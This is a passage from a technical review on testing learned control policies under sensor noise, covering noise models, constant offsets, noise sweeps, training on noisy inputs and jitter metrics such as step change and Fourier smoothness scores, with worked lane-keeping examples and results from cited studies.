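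Glossop and colleagues found the same pattern in four controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Independent noise in the observations did little harm, and a two-step spike did almost no harm even when it was very large. A sudden error that persisted did much more harm, and even small ones reduced performance a lot. Sawtooth and triangle waves in the observations quickly drove performance to zero.

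Constant offsets are also realistic. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026), a study of a robot hand that fits parts together, lists misaligned coordinate frames and errors in the camera's parameters as likely causes. Its policies had trained with independent noise of 1 cm. In simulation, their performance stayed above 60% with independent noise of 3 cm, but on one task, assembling a syringe, large constant offsets made the policy worse than one that received no object readings. A test with only independent noise is the easiest of the common choices, and passing it is weak evidence that a policy will work with a badly calibrated sensor.

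### Noise scaled to the reading

Some testers set the noise as a percentage of the reading. In the racing benchmark, Ali and colleagues give each measurement y an error with standard deviation σ|y|, so σ = 0.03 means 3% of the current value. This seems a convenient way to use one noise setting for measurements in metres, radians and metres per second.

Noise proportional to the reading becomes very small when the reading is near zero. The lane vehicle's reading is near zero at the lane centre, where the controller spends nearly all its time. With 5% noise, an offset of 0.02 m gets an error of 1 mm. Even 100% noise would raise the standard deviation of the true offset only from 0.0167 m to 0.0177 m, so tolerating it is weak evidence that the controller can handle noisy inputs.

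When noise is set as a percentage of the reading, the result also depends on where the zero point is, though not on whether the units are metres or centimetres. A sensor that measures offset from the lane centre reads 0 m there, so 5% noise adds no error. If it measured distance to the wall instead, it would read 1 m at the same position, and 5% noise would be 0.05 m, which is enough to matter. Similarly, at 3%, a heading of 0° has no noise, but the same heading written as 360° has noise with a standard deviation of almost 11°.

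Units also matter if the tester scales the noise to the length of the whole input vector. Changing the heading from radians to degrees multiplies that entry by about 57, which makes the vector longer and increases the noise on all the other entries. Ali and colleagues add a small constant to keep their noise from vanishing near zero. The effect of this constant also depends on the units, since 0.01 means 1 cm for a position in meters and about 0.6° for a heading in radians.

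Scaled noise is appropriate for a sensor whose error grows with the reading, such as one that measures the distance to faraway cars. In most other cases it is better to give each channel its own standard deviation in its own units. *Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) did this in a road test of a learned driving policy. At the highest noise level, the standard deviation was 0.102 m for the car's distance from its path, 0.30 m for the positions of other vehicles and 8.4° for those vehicles' headings.

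### Setting the level from measured error

The best source for these numbers is data from the real sensor. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) describe a perception error model, which takes the true positions of the objects around a simulated car and returns what a real perception system might report. They fit the model to the differences between perceived and true objects in recorded data, then place it between the simulated world and the driving policy. This takes much less computation than simulating the sensors' physics.

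A tester can make a simple estimate of the input noise from recorded drives for which the true positions are known. The tester subtracts the true value from each reading to get the error. The average error within a drive is that drive's offset, and the rest of the error varies over time. The tester then checks whether errors close together in time are similar and whether the error grows with the reading.

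Suppose the lane sensor's average error varies between drives with a standard deviation of 0.03 m, and the remaining error is independent from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.04 m. The variances add, so the total error has a standard deviation of 0.05 m. If the tester injects the two parts separately, the true offset has a standard deviation of 0.037 m. If the tester instead injects 0.05 m of independent noise, it is 0.024 m. The second test underestimates the spread in the true offset by about a third, even though the total injected error is the same.

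Piazzoni and colleagues also warn that how long an error lasts affects safety, since one long gap in detecting a vehicle is more worrying than several short ones. Missed objects need a separate model, because adding noise to a pedestrian's position can't represent a pedestrian the system didn't detect.

### The control rate

A test has to fix the control rate along with the noise. If the lane vehicle's controller ran at 100 steps per second instead of 10, with an independent error of 0.05 m at each step, the spread from the noise would fall from 0.017 m to 0.005 m, because the controller would average ten times as many errors in the same time. This improvement could be an artefact of the test, since reading a real sensor more often usually doesn't make its errors independent. Stating the correlation time of the noise in seconds avoids the problem.

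Some policies also issue several commands for each sensor reading. Malili's policies send 20 commands per second but execute 8 before they read the sensors again, so one bad reading can affect 0.4 s of motion. A test report should give the command rate, the sensor-reading rate, and any delay between the reading and the command.

### The baseline, the seeds and the log

Without a noise-free baseline, a tester may blame the noise for failures that would happen anyway. On one of Malili's two tasks, diffusion policies trained on clean data and given perfect readings still failed in 18% of runs.

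Noisy and noise-free runs should also share their random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulator's random draws. Suppose the tester compares one noisy run with one noise-free run to measure the effect of the constant 0.05 m offset. If both runs have the same random pushes, the effects of the pushes cancel in the difference, and the vehicle in the noisy run settles exactly 0.05 m to the right of the vehicle in the noise-free run. With different pushes, the difference would vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.024 m, about half the effect of the offset.

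Using the same seeds in runs with and without input noise only works if the random pushes (such as gusts of wind), the input noise and the policy's own random choices each have a separate random number generator. With a shared generator, turning on the noise also changes the pushes. To raise the noise level, the tester can multiply the same noise values by a larger factor. Sharing seeds helps less in traffic, where a small difference can change which car enters a junction first. The test still needs many seeds, and the number depends on how much the runs vary.

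The log must contain the true state, because the safety margin b(x) depends on it. It must also contain the reading, because the reading minus the true state is the noise the controller received, and a quick look at that difference catches many programming errors. Both the command the policy requested and the command the vehicle carried out are worth saving, because they can differ. In the road test by Guan and colleagues, for example, a safety layer replaced unsafe commands with the nearest safe ones.

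Finally, the log should record how each run ended. In the racing benchmark at noise level 1, the smallest average lateral error among the 15 combinations of controller and car model was 0.0052 m, from a combination that failed to complete the lap. Elsewhere, Ali and colleagues correct for this by assigning each failed run an error of half the track's width and a lap time of 15 s. But one controller that finished took 16.26 s, so it would have been given a better lap time if it had crashed. Reporting the share of failed runs separately is safer.

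### Raising the noise until the controller fails

A test at one noise level can easily miss the interesting part. Guan and colleagues drove a real car through left turns, with simulated traffic, at seven noise levels from 0 to 6. The spread of the steering angle, the yaw rate and the sideways speed hardly changed up to level 3 and grew after that. Someone who had tested only level 3 would have concluded that noise had no effect. (They made a single run per level, so the exact turning point is uncertain.)

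A good noise sweep starts below the measured sensor error and continues until the controller fails. Users need to know how far the failure level is above the measured error, because a controller that fails at ten times that error has a much larger margin than one that fails at 1.2 times.

Lee published such a sweep in *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (October 2026). A neural network estimated a simulated car's lateral offset and heading from camera images, and a conventional controller that plans with a model of the car steered it at 72 km/h, so only the perception was learned. Lee first ran a lap on each of two tracks without added noise, then multiplied both estimates at each step by a random factor between 1 − σ and 1 + σ. He raised σ from 0.5% until the car left its lane, and repeated this at three levels of road friction.

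| Friction coefficient | Track A: highest σ completed, then failed | Track B: highest σ completed, then failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.8%, 2.0% | 2.2%, 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.8%, 2.0% | 1.8%, 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.5%, 1.8% | 1.8%, 2.0% |

The noise level at which the car fails depends on the track and friction as well as the controller, so it is worth repeating a sweep in several conditions. Lee gives one result for each combination, so repeated laps could shift these thresholds.

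The thresholds are surprisingly low. For a car half a metre off centre, 2% noise is an error of at most 1 cm. This noise adds to the network's own errors, which are present even at σ = 0. Lee also set the filter that processes the readings for errors of only about 3 mm, which may have made it too sensitive. Because the noise scales with the car's distance from the centre, it almost disappears when the car is well centred. A percentage from this test therefore can't be compared with a noise level from a test that uses fixed noise in metres.

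Lee also used the sweep to estimate the network's error. He divided σ by the average error in the estimated road curvature and took the σ with the highest ratio, 1.5% on track A and 1.3% on track B, as the network's uncertainty. This method seems indirect. On track A with full friction, tripling σ from 0.5% to 1.5% raised the curvature error from about 0.0050 to only 0.0072 per metre, so the ratio rose mainly because σ did. A simulator has the car's true offset and heading, and comparing them with the network's estimates would measure the error directly.

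### Training on noisy inputs

Developers often add noise to a policy's training data, hoping the policy will rely less on a bad sensor. Malili's November 2026 preprint measures how much the noise reduces that reliance, and whether this helps once the policy is in control.

The study uses two simulated tasks from robomimic, a benchmark for robot arms. In Square, the robot fits a nut onto a peg, and in Can, it picks up a can and puts it elsewhere. Each task has 200 human demonstrations. Malili added independent Gaussian noise to the object's position in the training data and left the demonstrators' actions unchanged. Malili then trained a plain feed-forward network (MLP) policy and a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into a sequence of commands.

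The main open-loop measurement is a ratio, α. Malili shifted the object's reported position by 5 mm in each direction at recorded states from before the grasp, then divided the change in the noise-trained policy's commands by the change in those of a policy trained without noise. At α = 1 the noise-trained policy responds as strongly as the other policy, and at α = 0 it ignores the reported position.

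#### The discount law

According to Malili, a policy can ignore a reading of the object's position and still find the object because human demonstrators steer toward it. In the recordings, the position of the robot's own arm therefore shows roughly where the object is. Malili calls this second source of information an anchor.

Let the anchor's error have variance V and the reading's error have variance s². If the two errors are independent, an estimate that lies a fraction α of the way from the anchor to the reading has an error variance of

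(1 − α)²V + α²s²

which is smallest when

α = V/(V + s²)

A noisier reading gets less weight. Diffusion policies on Square behaved as if their anchor had an error of about 6.5 mm. With training noise of 12 mm, the formula gives 6.5²/(6.5² + 12²) ≈ 0.23, so these policies kept about 23% of their normal response to the reading.

Malili first tried to calculate V from the demonstrations with a linear model. That gave an anchor error of about 30 mm and a predicted α of 0.86, which was badly wrong. He then measured V from the policies trained at 12 mm of noise and used it to predict α at other noise levels. He wrote down the predictions before training the new policies.

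| Task and policy | Training noise (mm) | Measured α | Predicted, V from the 12 mm policy | Predicted, V from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, MLP | 6 | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.959 |
| Square, MLP | 24 | 0.315 | 0.295 | 0.597 |
| Square, diffusion | 6 | 0.431 | 0.525 | 0.960 |
| Square, diffusion | 24 | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.598 |
| Can, MLP | 6 | 0.814 | 0.849 | 0.941 |
| Can, MLP | 24 | 0.389 | 0.349 | 0.551 |
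| Can, diffusion | 6 | 0.527 | 0.542 | 0.946 |
| Can, diffusion | 9 | 0.354 | 0.359 | 0.888 |
| Can, diffusion | 18 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.683 |
| Can, diffusion | 24 | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.564 |

All ten predictions fell within the tolerance Malili set, with a mean absolute error of 0.025, compared with 0.37 for the predictions from the demonstrations. The law is only approximate. It implies that α/(1 − α) falls by a factor of 16 between 6 and 24 mm, but the measured ratio fell by a factor of 7 to 12. Malili also concedes that the tests were not designed to rule out other smooth curves through the same starting point.

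Malili can reasonably reject the simpler explanation that the policies have no anchor and behave as if the sensor were noisier than it is. Such policies would pull every estimate toward the object's average position, even with perfect readings, producing a bias of 37% to 75% of the normal response. The measured bias was at most 5%.

#### A constant offset looks like a moved object

An α of 0.23 looks like good protection against a faulty sensor. Malili tested this in closed loop by shifting the sensor reading by 10 mm for the whole run and measuring how far the gripper's aim had moved when the gripper started to close. If the protection held in closed loop, the aim would move by only α times the shift, or 2.3 mm.

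It moved further than that in all 24 noise-trained policies. Fifteen of these were competent enough, and had an α far enough below 1, for a fair test. Eight followed the offset fully by Malili's criterion and seven followed it partly. None kept its open-loop protection, although the uncertainty interval for one of the 15 reaches down to α. Malili had predicted that all would follow the offset fully, so he reports the result as mixed.

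A policy that reaches for a moved can must also reach for the wrong place when the sensor is off, for the same reason as the lane vehicle with a constant sensor error. Two runs with the same starting position show why. In one, the can is in its usual place but the sensor reports it 10 mm too far to the left. In the other, the can really is 10 mm further left and the sensor is correct. The policy gets the same first reading in both runs, so it issues the same command, the arm moves in the same way, and the next inputs are the same again. This continues until the gripper touches something.

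The anchor can't help, because the arm's position indicated where the object was only while demonstrators who could see the object were moving the arm. In closed loop, the policy moves the arm according to the faulty reading, so the arm's position comes to match that reading.

Seven policies followed the offset only partly. To check whether this was real protection, Malili moved the real object by 10 mm and gave the MLPs correct readings. Their aim shifted by almost the same amount as it had with the false reading, with a correlation of 0.94 across 16 policies. The three MLPs in the partial group followed the real object only 60–81% of the way, so their apparent protection was a weaker response to the object's position. Malili did not run this check on the diffusion policies, and some of them may have had partial protection.

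The argument about identical inputs applies beyond this experiment, to any policy whose only information about the object comes through the faulty sensor. It would not apply if the policy also had a second sensor that doesn't share the fault, such as a camera that sees the gripper and the can together.

#### The cost in closed loop

Training on noisy inputs also made the diffusion policies worse at the task itself. These are their success rates with perfect readings:

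| Training noise (mm) | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 24 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

With independent reading noise of 12 mm, no group of noise-trained diffusion policies did better on average than the policies trained on clean data. The MLPs' success, by contrast, depended only weakly on α, and on Square, noise training raised their success under noisy readings by 17 to 30 percentage points.

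Malili noticed the link between α and success only after seeing the data, so he tested it on new diffusion policies for Can, trained with 9 and 18 mm of noise. From the measured α he predicted success rates of 0.760 and 0.402, and the policies achieved 0.758 and 0.375. A curve based on the training noise alone predicts almost the same rates, 0.747 and 0.397, so the experiment can't show whether low α causes the failures or whether the noise causes both.

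Other results on training with noise are also mixed. When Glossop and colleagues added noise to the observations during training, performance on the cart-pole task fell to nearly zero. But the robot hand that assembles parts was trained with 1 cm of noise and still worked on real hardware.

Malili's study ran entirely in simulation, with synthetic Gaussian noise on a position and no camera images. Each configuration had only two training seeds, and each policy's success rate comes from only 30 to 60 runs. The study is a preprint by one author, who states that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the text and code from his instructions, while he designed the tests, ran the experiments and reviewed the output. But the code is public, and Malili lists every registered prediction, including those that failed. I trust the explanation of the constant offset more than the exact form of the law or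 the size of the loss in success, because anyone can check that explanation by reasoning.

Four conditions are worth running when a policy was trained on noisy data: perfect readings, independent noise, a constant offset, and correct readings of an object that has moved. Without the last condition, a policy that reacts too slowly to real changes can look robust to noise.

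## How input noise produces non-smooth control, and how to measure it

Input noise reaches the vehicle only through the commands, so it shows up in them first. When the lane vehicle's expert has exact readings and only random pushes to correct, its command typically changes by 0.02 m/s from one step to the next. Independent reading errors of 0.1 m raise that to 0.31 m/s, about 15 times as much, while the spread of the vehicle's offset only about doubles, from 0.017 m to 0.037 m. A tester who measures only the vehicle's position will miss most of the effect.

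### One time step

Suppose the true state is x and the controller reads x + n. If n is small, the error in the command is roughly

π(x + n) − π(x) ≈ J·n

where J is the slope of the policy π at x. For a controller u = −Kx, the slope is −K everywhere, so a gain of 2 turns a reading error of 0.1 m into a command error of 0.2 m/s. A network with several inputs and outputs has a table of slopes, one for each pair of input and command, called the Jacobian. It's the network's gain at that state, and standard software can compute it. The network in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) even outputs its table of gains directly, then multiplies it by the state to get the command.

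When a command depends on many inputs, its error depends on whether the input errors are independent. Suppose a command depends on 10,000 pixels, each with a slope of 0.01. If the pixel errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, they mostly cancel, and the command's error has a standard deviation of 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000 = 0.1. If a change in the light shifts every pixel by 0.1 in the same direction, the command's error is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10.

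The second figure is also the limit set by the Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which the command never changes by more than L times the change in the input. A small L therefore guarantees a small response to noise. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) treats L as a measure of worst-case sensitivity. In the pixel example, ordinary noise produces only 1% of the worst-case change, so a large L doesn't show that ordinary noise will cause a large response.

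### Closing the loop

The command error then moves the vehicle, and the next reading contains that movement as well as a new error. To see the effect of noise alone, set the random pushes to zero and write a = 0.1K for the share of the reading that one step corrects. The loop becomes

x(t+1) = (1 − a)x(t) − a·n(t)

Let the errors be independent with standard deviation s. The offset's variance v settles where v = (1 − a)²v + a²s², which gives v = s²·a/(2 − a). The current error n(t) is independent of x(t), so the command's variance is K²(v + s²), and its standard deviation is

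Ks·√(2/(2 − a))

This is the control uncertainty once the vehicle has settled. For the step-to-step change, subtract one command from the next:

u(t+1) − u(t) = −K[n(t+1) − (1 + a)n(t) − a·x(t)]

The three terms are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the change simplifies to

Ks·√((4 + 2a)/(2 − a))

With s = 0.1 m, the formulas give these values:

| Gain K | Offset (m) | Command, noise added to recorded states (m/s) | Command, closed loop (m/s) | Step-to-step change, closed loop (m/s) |
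|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.200 | 1.60 | 3.58 | 6.79 |

Doubling the gain from 2 to 4 more than doubles the step-to-step change, but the offset grows by less than 2 cm. At these gains, an open-loop test on recorded states gives a nearly correct estimate of the command's spread. At a gain of 16, the closed-loop spread is more than twice the open-loop estimate, because the vehicle overshoots after every error and the controller then has to correct the overshoot.

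Successive commands have a correlation of −a/2. After an error pushes the vehicle to one side, the next command tends to push it back. At a gain of 16, the correlation is −0.8 and the commands mostly alternate in sign.

Al Makdah and colleagues warn that a guarantee about a controller's response to one input may not hold in closed loop. For example, if reading errors never exceed 0.1 m, a lane vehicle controller with a gain of 16 responds to any single error with a command of at most 1.6 m/s. But errors in the worst possible order can move the vehicle 0.4 m off centre, and one more error then produces a command of 8 m/s. Above a gain of 20, the response to a single error is still limited, but successive commands grow without bound.

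#### The timing of the errors

All of this assumed independent errors. Here is the expert (K = 2) with other kinds of error of the same size, using the autoregressive noise from the earlier table of sensor errors:

| Error in the reading, 0.1 m | Step-to-step change (m/s) | Control uncertainty (m/s) | Offset (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent at each step | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.033 |
| Correlated in time | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.083 |
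| Constant within each run | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |

The noise that makes the commands roughest moves the vehicle least. With a constant offset, the commands settle at zero with no jitter or control uncertainty, so smooth commands are not evidence that the sensor is good.

### Causes other than a noisy sensor

*LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes fluctuating commands to both observation noise and non-smoothness in the policy itself. An earlier paper, *LipsNet*, attributed them only to the network's high Lipschitz constant. The later account is better because the policy's gain multiplies the noise, so commands can be rough when a policy with moderate gain has a bad sensor or when one with high gain has a good sensor.

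#### Sharp bends in the learned function

Where do steep policies come from? Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, give an answer for a common kind of reinforcement learning. In these methods a second network, the critic, estimates the value Q(x, u) of issuing command u in state x, and the policy learns to pick the command with the highest value. At that command the slope of Q with respect to u is zero. If x changes slightly, the best command has to move so that the slope stays zero, and this gives

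slope of the best command = −Q_xu / Q_uu

Here Q_uu is the curvature of the value at its peak, and Q_xu is how fast its slope in u changes with the state. A flat peak makes the best command very sensitive to the state.

For the lane vehicle, a critic that looks one step ahead and penalizes the squared command with weight c is Q = −(x + 0.1u)² − cu². Then Q_xu = −0.2 and Q_uu = −2(0.01 + c), so the gain is 0.1/(0.01 + c). Raising c from 0 to 0.04 makes the peak of Q over u sharper, which lowers the gain from 10 to 2.

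A flat peak also magnifies the critic's mistakes. Let c = 0 and add a small ripple, 0.001u·sin(100x), to the critic's estimate. The best command becomes −10x + 0.05·sin(100x), which differs from the original by at most 0.05 m/s. But the gain now swings between 5 and 15 every few centimetres. (This matters for reading errors of a few millimetres. An error of 0.1 m spans several ripples, and the slope at one point no longer describes the response.)

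Lee and colleagues present the critic as the root cause of rough commands. This explanation can apply only to policies that learn from a critic, so it doesn't cover plain imitation. Their formula also requires the critic to have a properly curved peak, but critics trained without their added terms had one at only 14–47% of the states visited.

#### Switching between constraints

Some controllers end in an optimisation layer, which replaces the network's output with the closest command that satisfies a set of constraints. Suppose the layer lets the lane vehicle cover at most half of its remaining distance to the wall in one step. With the wall at x = 1, the constraint is u ≤ 5(1 − x). If the network always outputs 1 m/s to the left, the constraint has no effect below x = 0.8, and reading errors there don't change the command. Past 0.8 m, the constraint sets the command, and the gain jumps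 from 0 to 5. A vehicle at exactly 0.8 m with reading errors of 0.1 m receives a command of 1 m/s about half of the time, and its commands average 0.6 m/s the rest of the time.

In that example the command bends but doesn't jump. It can jump when two different commands are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, because a tiny measurement error then determines which one the controller picks. Lee and colleagues note that their formula may fail when the best command isn't unique or lies at the edge of the allowed range.

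#### Differentiated signals

A controller that needs a speed but has only a position sensor can estimate the speed by dividing the difference between two readings by the time between them. With independent errors of 0.1 m and steps of 0.1 s, the estimate has an error of √2 × 0.1/0.1, or 1.4 m/s. If the expert's rule also includes a damping term of −0.2 times the estimated speed, the whole rule becomes u(t) = −4y(t) + 2y(t−1), where y(t) is the reading. This doubles the rule's immediate response to a new error. Reading the sensor 100 times per second would raise the speed error to 14 m/s if the position errors stayed independent.

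#### Oscillation without noise

Some policies jitter even when their input has no noise. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, built a noise-free one-dimensional task in which the command adds directly to the position, so the ideal command equals the distance to the goal. The trained policies instead gave almost only strong commands in one direction or the other, and they oscillated around the goal. Mysore and colleagues suspect that policies learn this behaviour early in training and then fail to escape it.

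A lane controller that always commands 1 m/s toward the centre does the same thing. From x = 0.25 the vehicle moves to 0.15, then 0.05, then −0.05, and then alternates between the last two positions forever. It stays within 5 cm of the centre, but its command changes by 2 m/s at every step. Only the noise-free baseline can show that the controller itself causes this switching.

Mysore and colleagues also found that networks seemed more prone to learn such behaviour when they could act much faster than the system responds.

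### Measures of jitter

*Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (2024) distinguishes the smoothness of the learned function from the oscillation observable in a run, and measures the oscillation. This is the right choice for closed-loop tests because the commands that reach the motors depend on the sensor and the vehicle as well as the network.

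The simplest measure is the mean absolute step change, the average of |u(t+1) − u(t)| over the run. It has the same units as the command. Some papers square the changes before averaging, which gives more weight to large ones.

Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration. In papers on controllers, it often means the second difference of the commands, u(t+1) − 2u(t) + u(t−1), which measures how much the change in command differs from one step to the next. The two meanings differ unless the command is a speed, so anyone reporting jerk should state which one they use.

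To find the share of high-frequency energy, the tester applies a Fourier transform, which splits the control profile into sine waves of different frequencies. The tester then picks a cut-off frequency and divides the energy above it by the total energy.

The last measure is the largest rate of change, which is the biggest change in the command between consecutive steps of the run, divided by the duration of a step. This is the Lipschitz constant of the command over time. Papers also use "Lipschitz constant" for the policy's Lipschitz constant with respect to its inputs, which is a different quantity.

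Here are the four measures for five control profiles of the lane vehicle, each lasting 40 s with ten commands per second:

| Control profile | Mean step change (m/s) | Mean second difference (m/s) | Energy above 2.5 Hz | Largest rate of change (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 2, reading noise 0.1 m | 0.25 | 0.43 | 55% | about 10 |
| Gain 4, reading noise 0.1 m | 0.55 | 0.97 | 61% | about 22 |
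| Alternating between +1 and −1 m/s | 2.00 | 4.00 | 100% | 20 |
| A single jump from −1 to +1 m/s | 0.005 | 0.010 | under 1% | 20 |
| Slow sway of ±0.5 m/s every 10 s | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0% | 0.3 |

The energy share barely differs between the two gains because it doesn't depend on the size of the commands. The largest rate of change doesn't show whether the command jumped once or alternated constantly. It also grows with the length of the run, simply because a longer run has more chances for an extreme value. At a gain of 2, it would be about 12 m/s² after 400 s. The single jump barely affects the mean step change and second difference, even though it could be a violent swerve.

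All four measures barely register the sway, even though it moves the vehicle 0.8 m to either side of its path. The second difference registers it least, because it amplifies fast changes and shrinks slow ones.

#### The measures on real policies

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied several of these measures to the same policies in *Athena-WBC*. The policies make a simulated 80 kg humanoid robot copy recorded human movements, and they differ only in how their training discouraged rough commands.

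| Penalty on rough commands | Success on hard movements | Mean squared step change | Action jerk | Energy at 8–25 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 91.8% | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.9% |
| None | 95.3% | 1.46 | 2.01 | 6.3% |
| Separate, on step changes | 93.3% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.1% |
| Separate, on second differences | 93.4% | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.7% |

Removing the penalty raised both the success rate and jitter, so choosing a controller by success rate alone would have favored the roughest one. High-frequency energy increased in 4,309 of 4,319 movements.

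The policy without a penalty is the roughest by every measure, but which of the other two is smoother depends on the measure. The policy with the penalty in the reward is slightly smoother by step change and jerk. The policy with the penalty on second differences is smoother by energy share, with the lower share in 3,441 of the 4,319 movements.

Jiang and colleagues also saw a slow sway in some of their final policies, and stronger smoothness penalties did not remove it. They argue that a slow sway changes little at each step, so it adds little to a penalty on those changes. The lane vehicle's numbers support that explanation.

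#### The Fourier smoothness score

Many papers condense the whole spectrum into one number that Mysore and colleagues introduced:

Sm = (2/(n·f_s)) Σ Mᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ and Mᵢ are the frequency and amplitude of each sine wave, n is the number of waves and f_s is the sampling frequency. A higher score means more or faster oscillation. Mysore and colleagues chose this score because the network's commands often had no clear peak frequency. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) also uses it, and *DAMPER* (2026) uses it to compare five smoothing methods.

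Unlike the energy share, the score depends on the size of the commands as well as their frequency, so a small, fast tremor can get the same score as a large, slow swing. Mysore and colleagues also caution that scores from different problems may not be comparable.

Comparisons between papers look risky even on the same problem. Mysore and colleagues report 0.008 and Kwak and Hwang report 0.296 for a lunar-lander task with the same basic learning algorithm. Their trained policies may differ, but a factor of about 36 suggests that the papers may also scale the Fourier amplitudes differently.

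Smoothness scores from simulation can also be misleading. Mysore and colleagues trained drone controllers to keep successive commands similar. In simulation, these controllers scored 0.056 (in thousandths, where lower is smoother), and a tuned conventional controller scored 0.29. In real flight the order reversed, with the trained controllers scoring 1.10 and the conventional one 0.40. Adding noise to the simulated readings is one way to look for such a reversal before a flight. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026), for example, tests each trained policy over 100 episodes with Gaussian observation noise.

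#### What the sampling rate does

These numbers are hard to interpret without the control rate. If the lane vehicle's controller runs at 100 steps per second instead of 10, still with independent errors of 0.1 m, the typical step change from noise at a gain of 2 falls only from 0.31 to 0.29 m/s. The step change from the slow sway falls to a tenth, because each step is ten times shorter.

Dividing by the length of the step makes the comparison work for the sway but not for noise, whose typical rate of change rises from 3.1 to 29 m/s². No single rescaling works for both. Kwak and Hwang define smoothness over time with the interval between steps set to 1, which is harmless within one task at a fixed rate but hides the problem when rates differ.

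The Fourier measures also depend on the sampling rate. The lane vehicle's ten commands per second can't represent any frequency above 5 Hz, so the 8–25 Hz band that Jiang and colleagues used can't be measured for it. The formula for the score Sm includes the sampling frequency. If M is the true amplitude of each wave, the same 40 s recording of a sway scores 100 times lower at 100 Hz than at 10 Hz. If M is the raw output of a typical Fourier routine, which grows with the number of samples, the score is 10 times lower.

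The most reliable way to compare two controllers is to run them at the same rate. If that isn't possible, the tester can filter both control profiles to the same range of frequencies and resample them to a common rate. A report should give the mean step change in the command's own units, the largest step change, the control rate and the run length. A plot of the spectrum, or of a few control profiles, will show slow sways that these numbers don't reflect.

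### Prediction error, crashes and smoothness in the same networks

An older experiment, *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024), shows how these measures relate to actual driving. It compares small networks whose connections imitate two kinds of biological synapse. In an electrical synapse, the current depends on the difference between the two neurons' potentials. In a chemical synapse, the sending neuron opens channels in the receiving neuron. The paper also compares a sparse four-layer wiring with one that connects every neuron to every other.

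The networks learned from recordings of human drivers to predict the road's curvature from camera images, and the predicted curvature sets the steering. Farsang and colleagues first measured the squared prediction error on held-out recordings. They then had each network steer in the VISTA simulator for 125 runs in each combination of season and noise condition, and counted a crash whenever the car left the road. Some runs had Gaussian noise in the camera images, though the networks had trained without it. To measure smoothness, the team used the largest rate of change of the network's output during a run. The crash columns give summer first, then winter, and the last column is for summer.

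| Network (neurons) | Prediction error | Crashes, no noise | Crashes, noise variance 0.1 | Crashes, noise variance 0.2 | Largest rate of change, no noise → variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, sparse (19) | 0.173 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 11%, 1% | 0.0081 → 0.0115 |
| Chemical, full (19) | 0.200 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 18%, 2% | 0.0076 → 0.0124 |
| Electrical, sparse (19) | 0.174 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 20%, 8% | 0.0107 → 0.0143 |
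| Electrical, sparse (64) | 0.163 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 5%, 3% | 0.0109 → 0.0124 |
| Electrical, full (64) | 0.219 | 0%, 2% | 9%, 6% | 68%, 25% | 0.0076 → 0.0126 |

Noise made the output rougher in all ten combinations of network and season, by 14% to 66%. That agrees with the derivation for the lane vehicle. It says little about crashes, though. Four of the five networks had no crashes at the lower noise level despite their rougher output, and the noise had to double in variance before they left the road. (With no crashes in 125 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4%.)

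Smoothness poorly predicted which network would crash. In summer without noise, the fully connected electrical network tied for the smoothest output of the five, but it crashed in 68% of the summer runs at the highest noise level. The 64-neuron sparse electrical network had the roughest output in summer without noise and crashed least. Farsang and colleagues caution that some of the fully connected electrical network's scores may not be relevant, since it couldn't stay on the road. A network that reacts too little also looks smooth, which may explain the mismatch between smoothness and crashes. For example, a lane controller that always outputs u = 0 gets a perfect score on every measure of jitter but drifts into the wall.

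The study concludes that chemical synapses give significantly smoother driving. With the sparse wiring, the chemical network had the lowest rate of change in both seasons, with and without noise. But the variation was large, and the 19-neuron electrical network's summer range of 0.0107 ± 0.0097 includes every other network's average. Smoother output also didn't clearly reduce crashes. At the highest noise level, the 64-neuron electrical network crashed in about 6 of its 125 summer runs and the sparse chemical network in about 14, a difference that could be due to chance.

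Prediction error was a better guide to crash rates here than earlier sections gave reason to expect. Ranking the five networks by prediction error gave almost the same order as ranking them by average crash rate at the highest noise level, and only third and fourth place were swapped. All five had the same training data and the same kind of image-processing layers, so they may have made similar kinds of mistakes, as the lane policies with gains of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 did.

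## When non-smooth control is a danger

Whether jitter is dangerous depends on what the commands control and how much room the vehicle has left. Jitter alone did not predict which of Farsang and colleagues' networks would crash.

### Heat, vibration and grip

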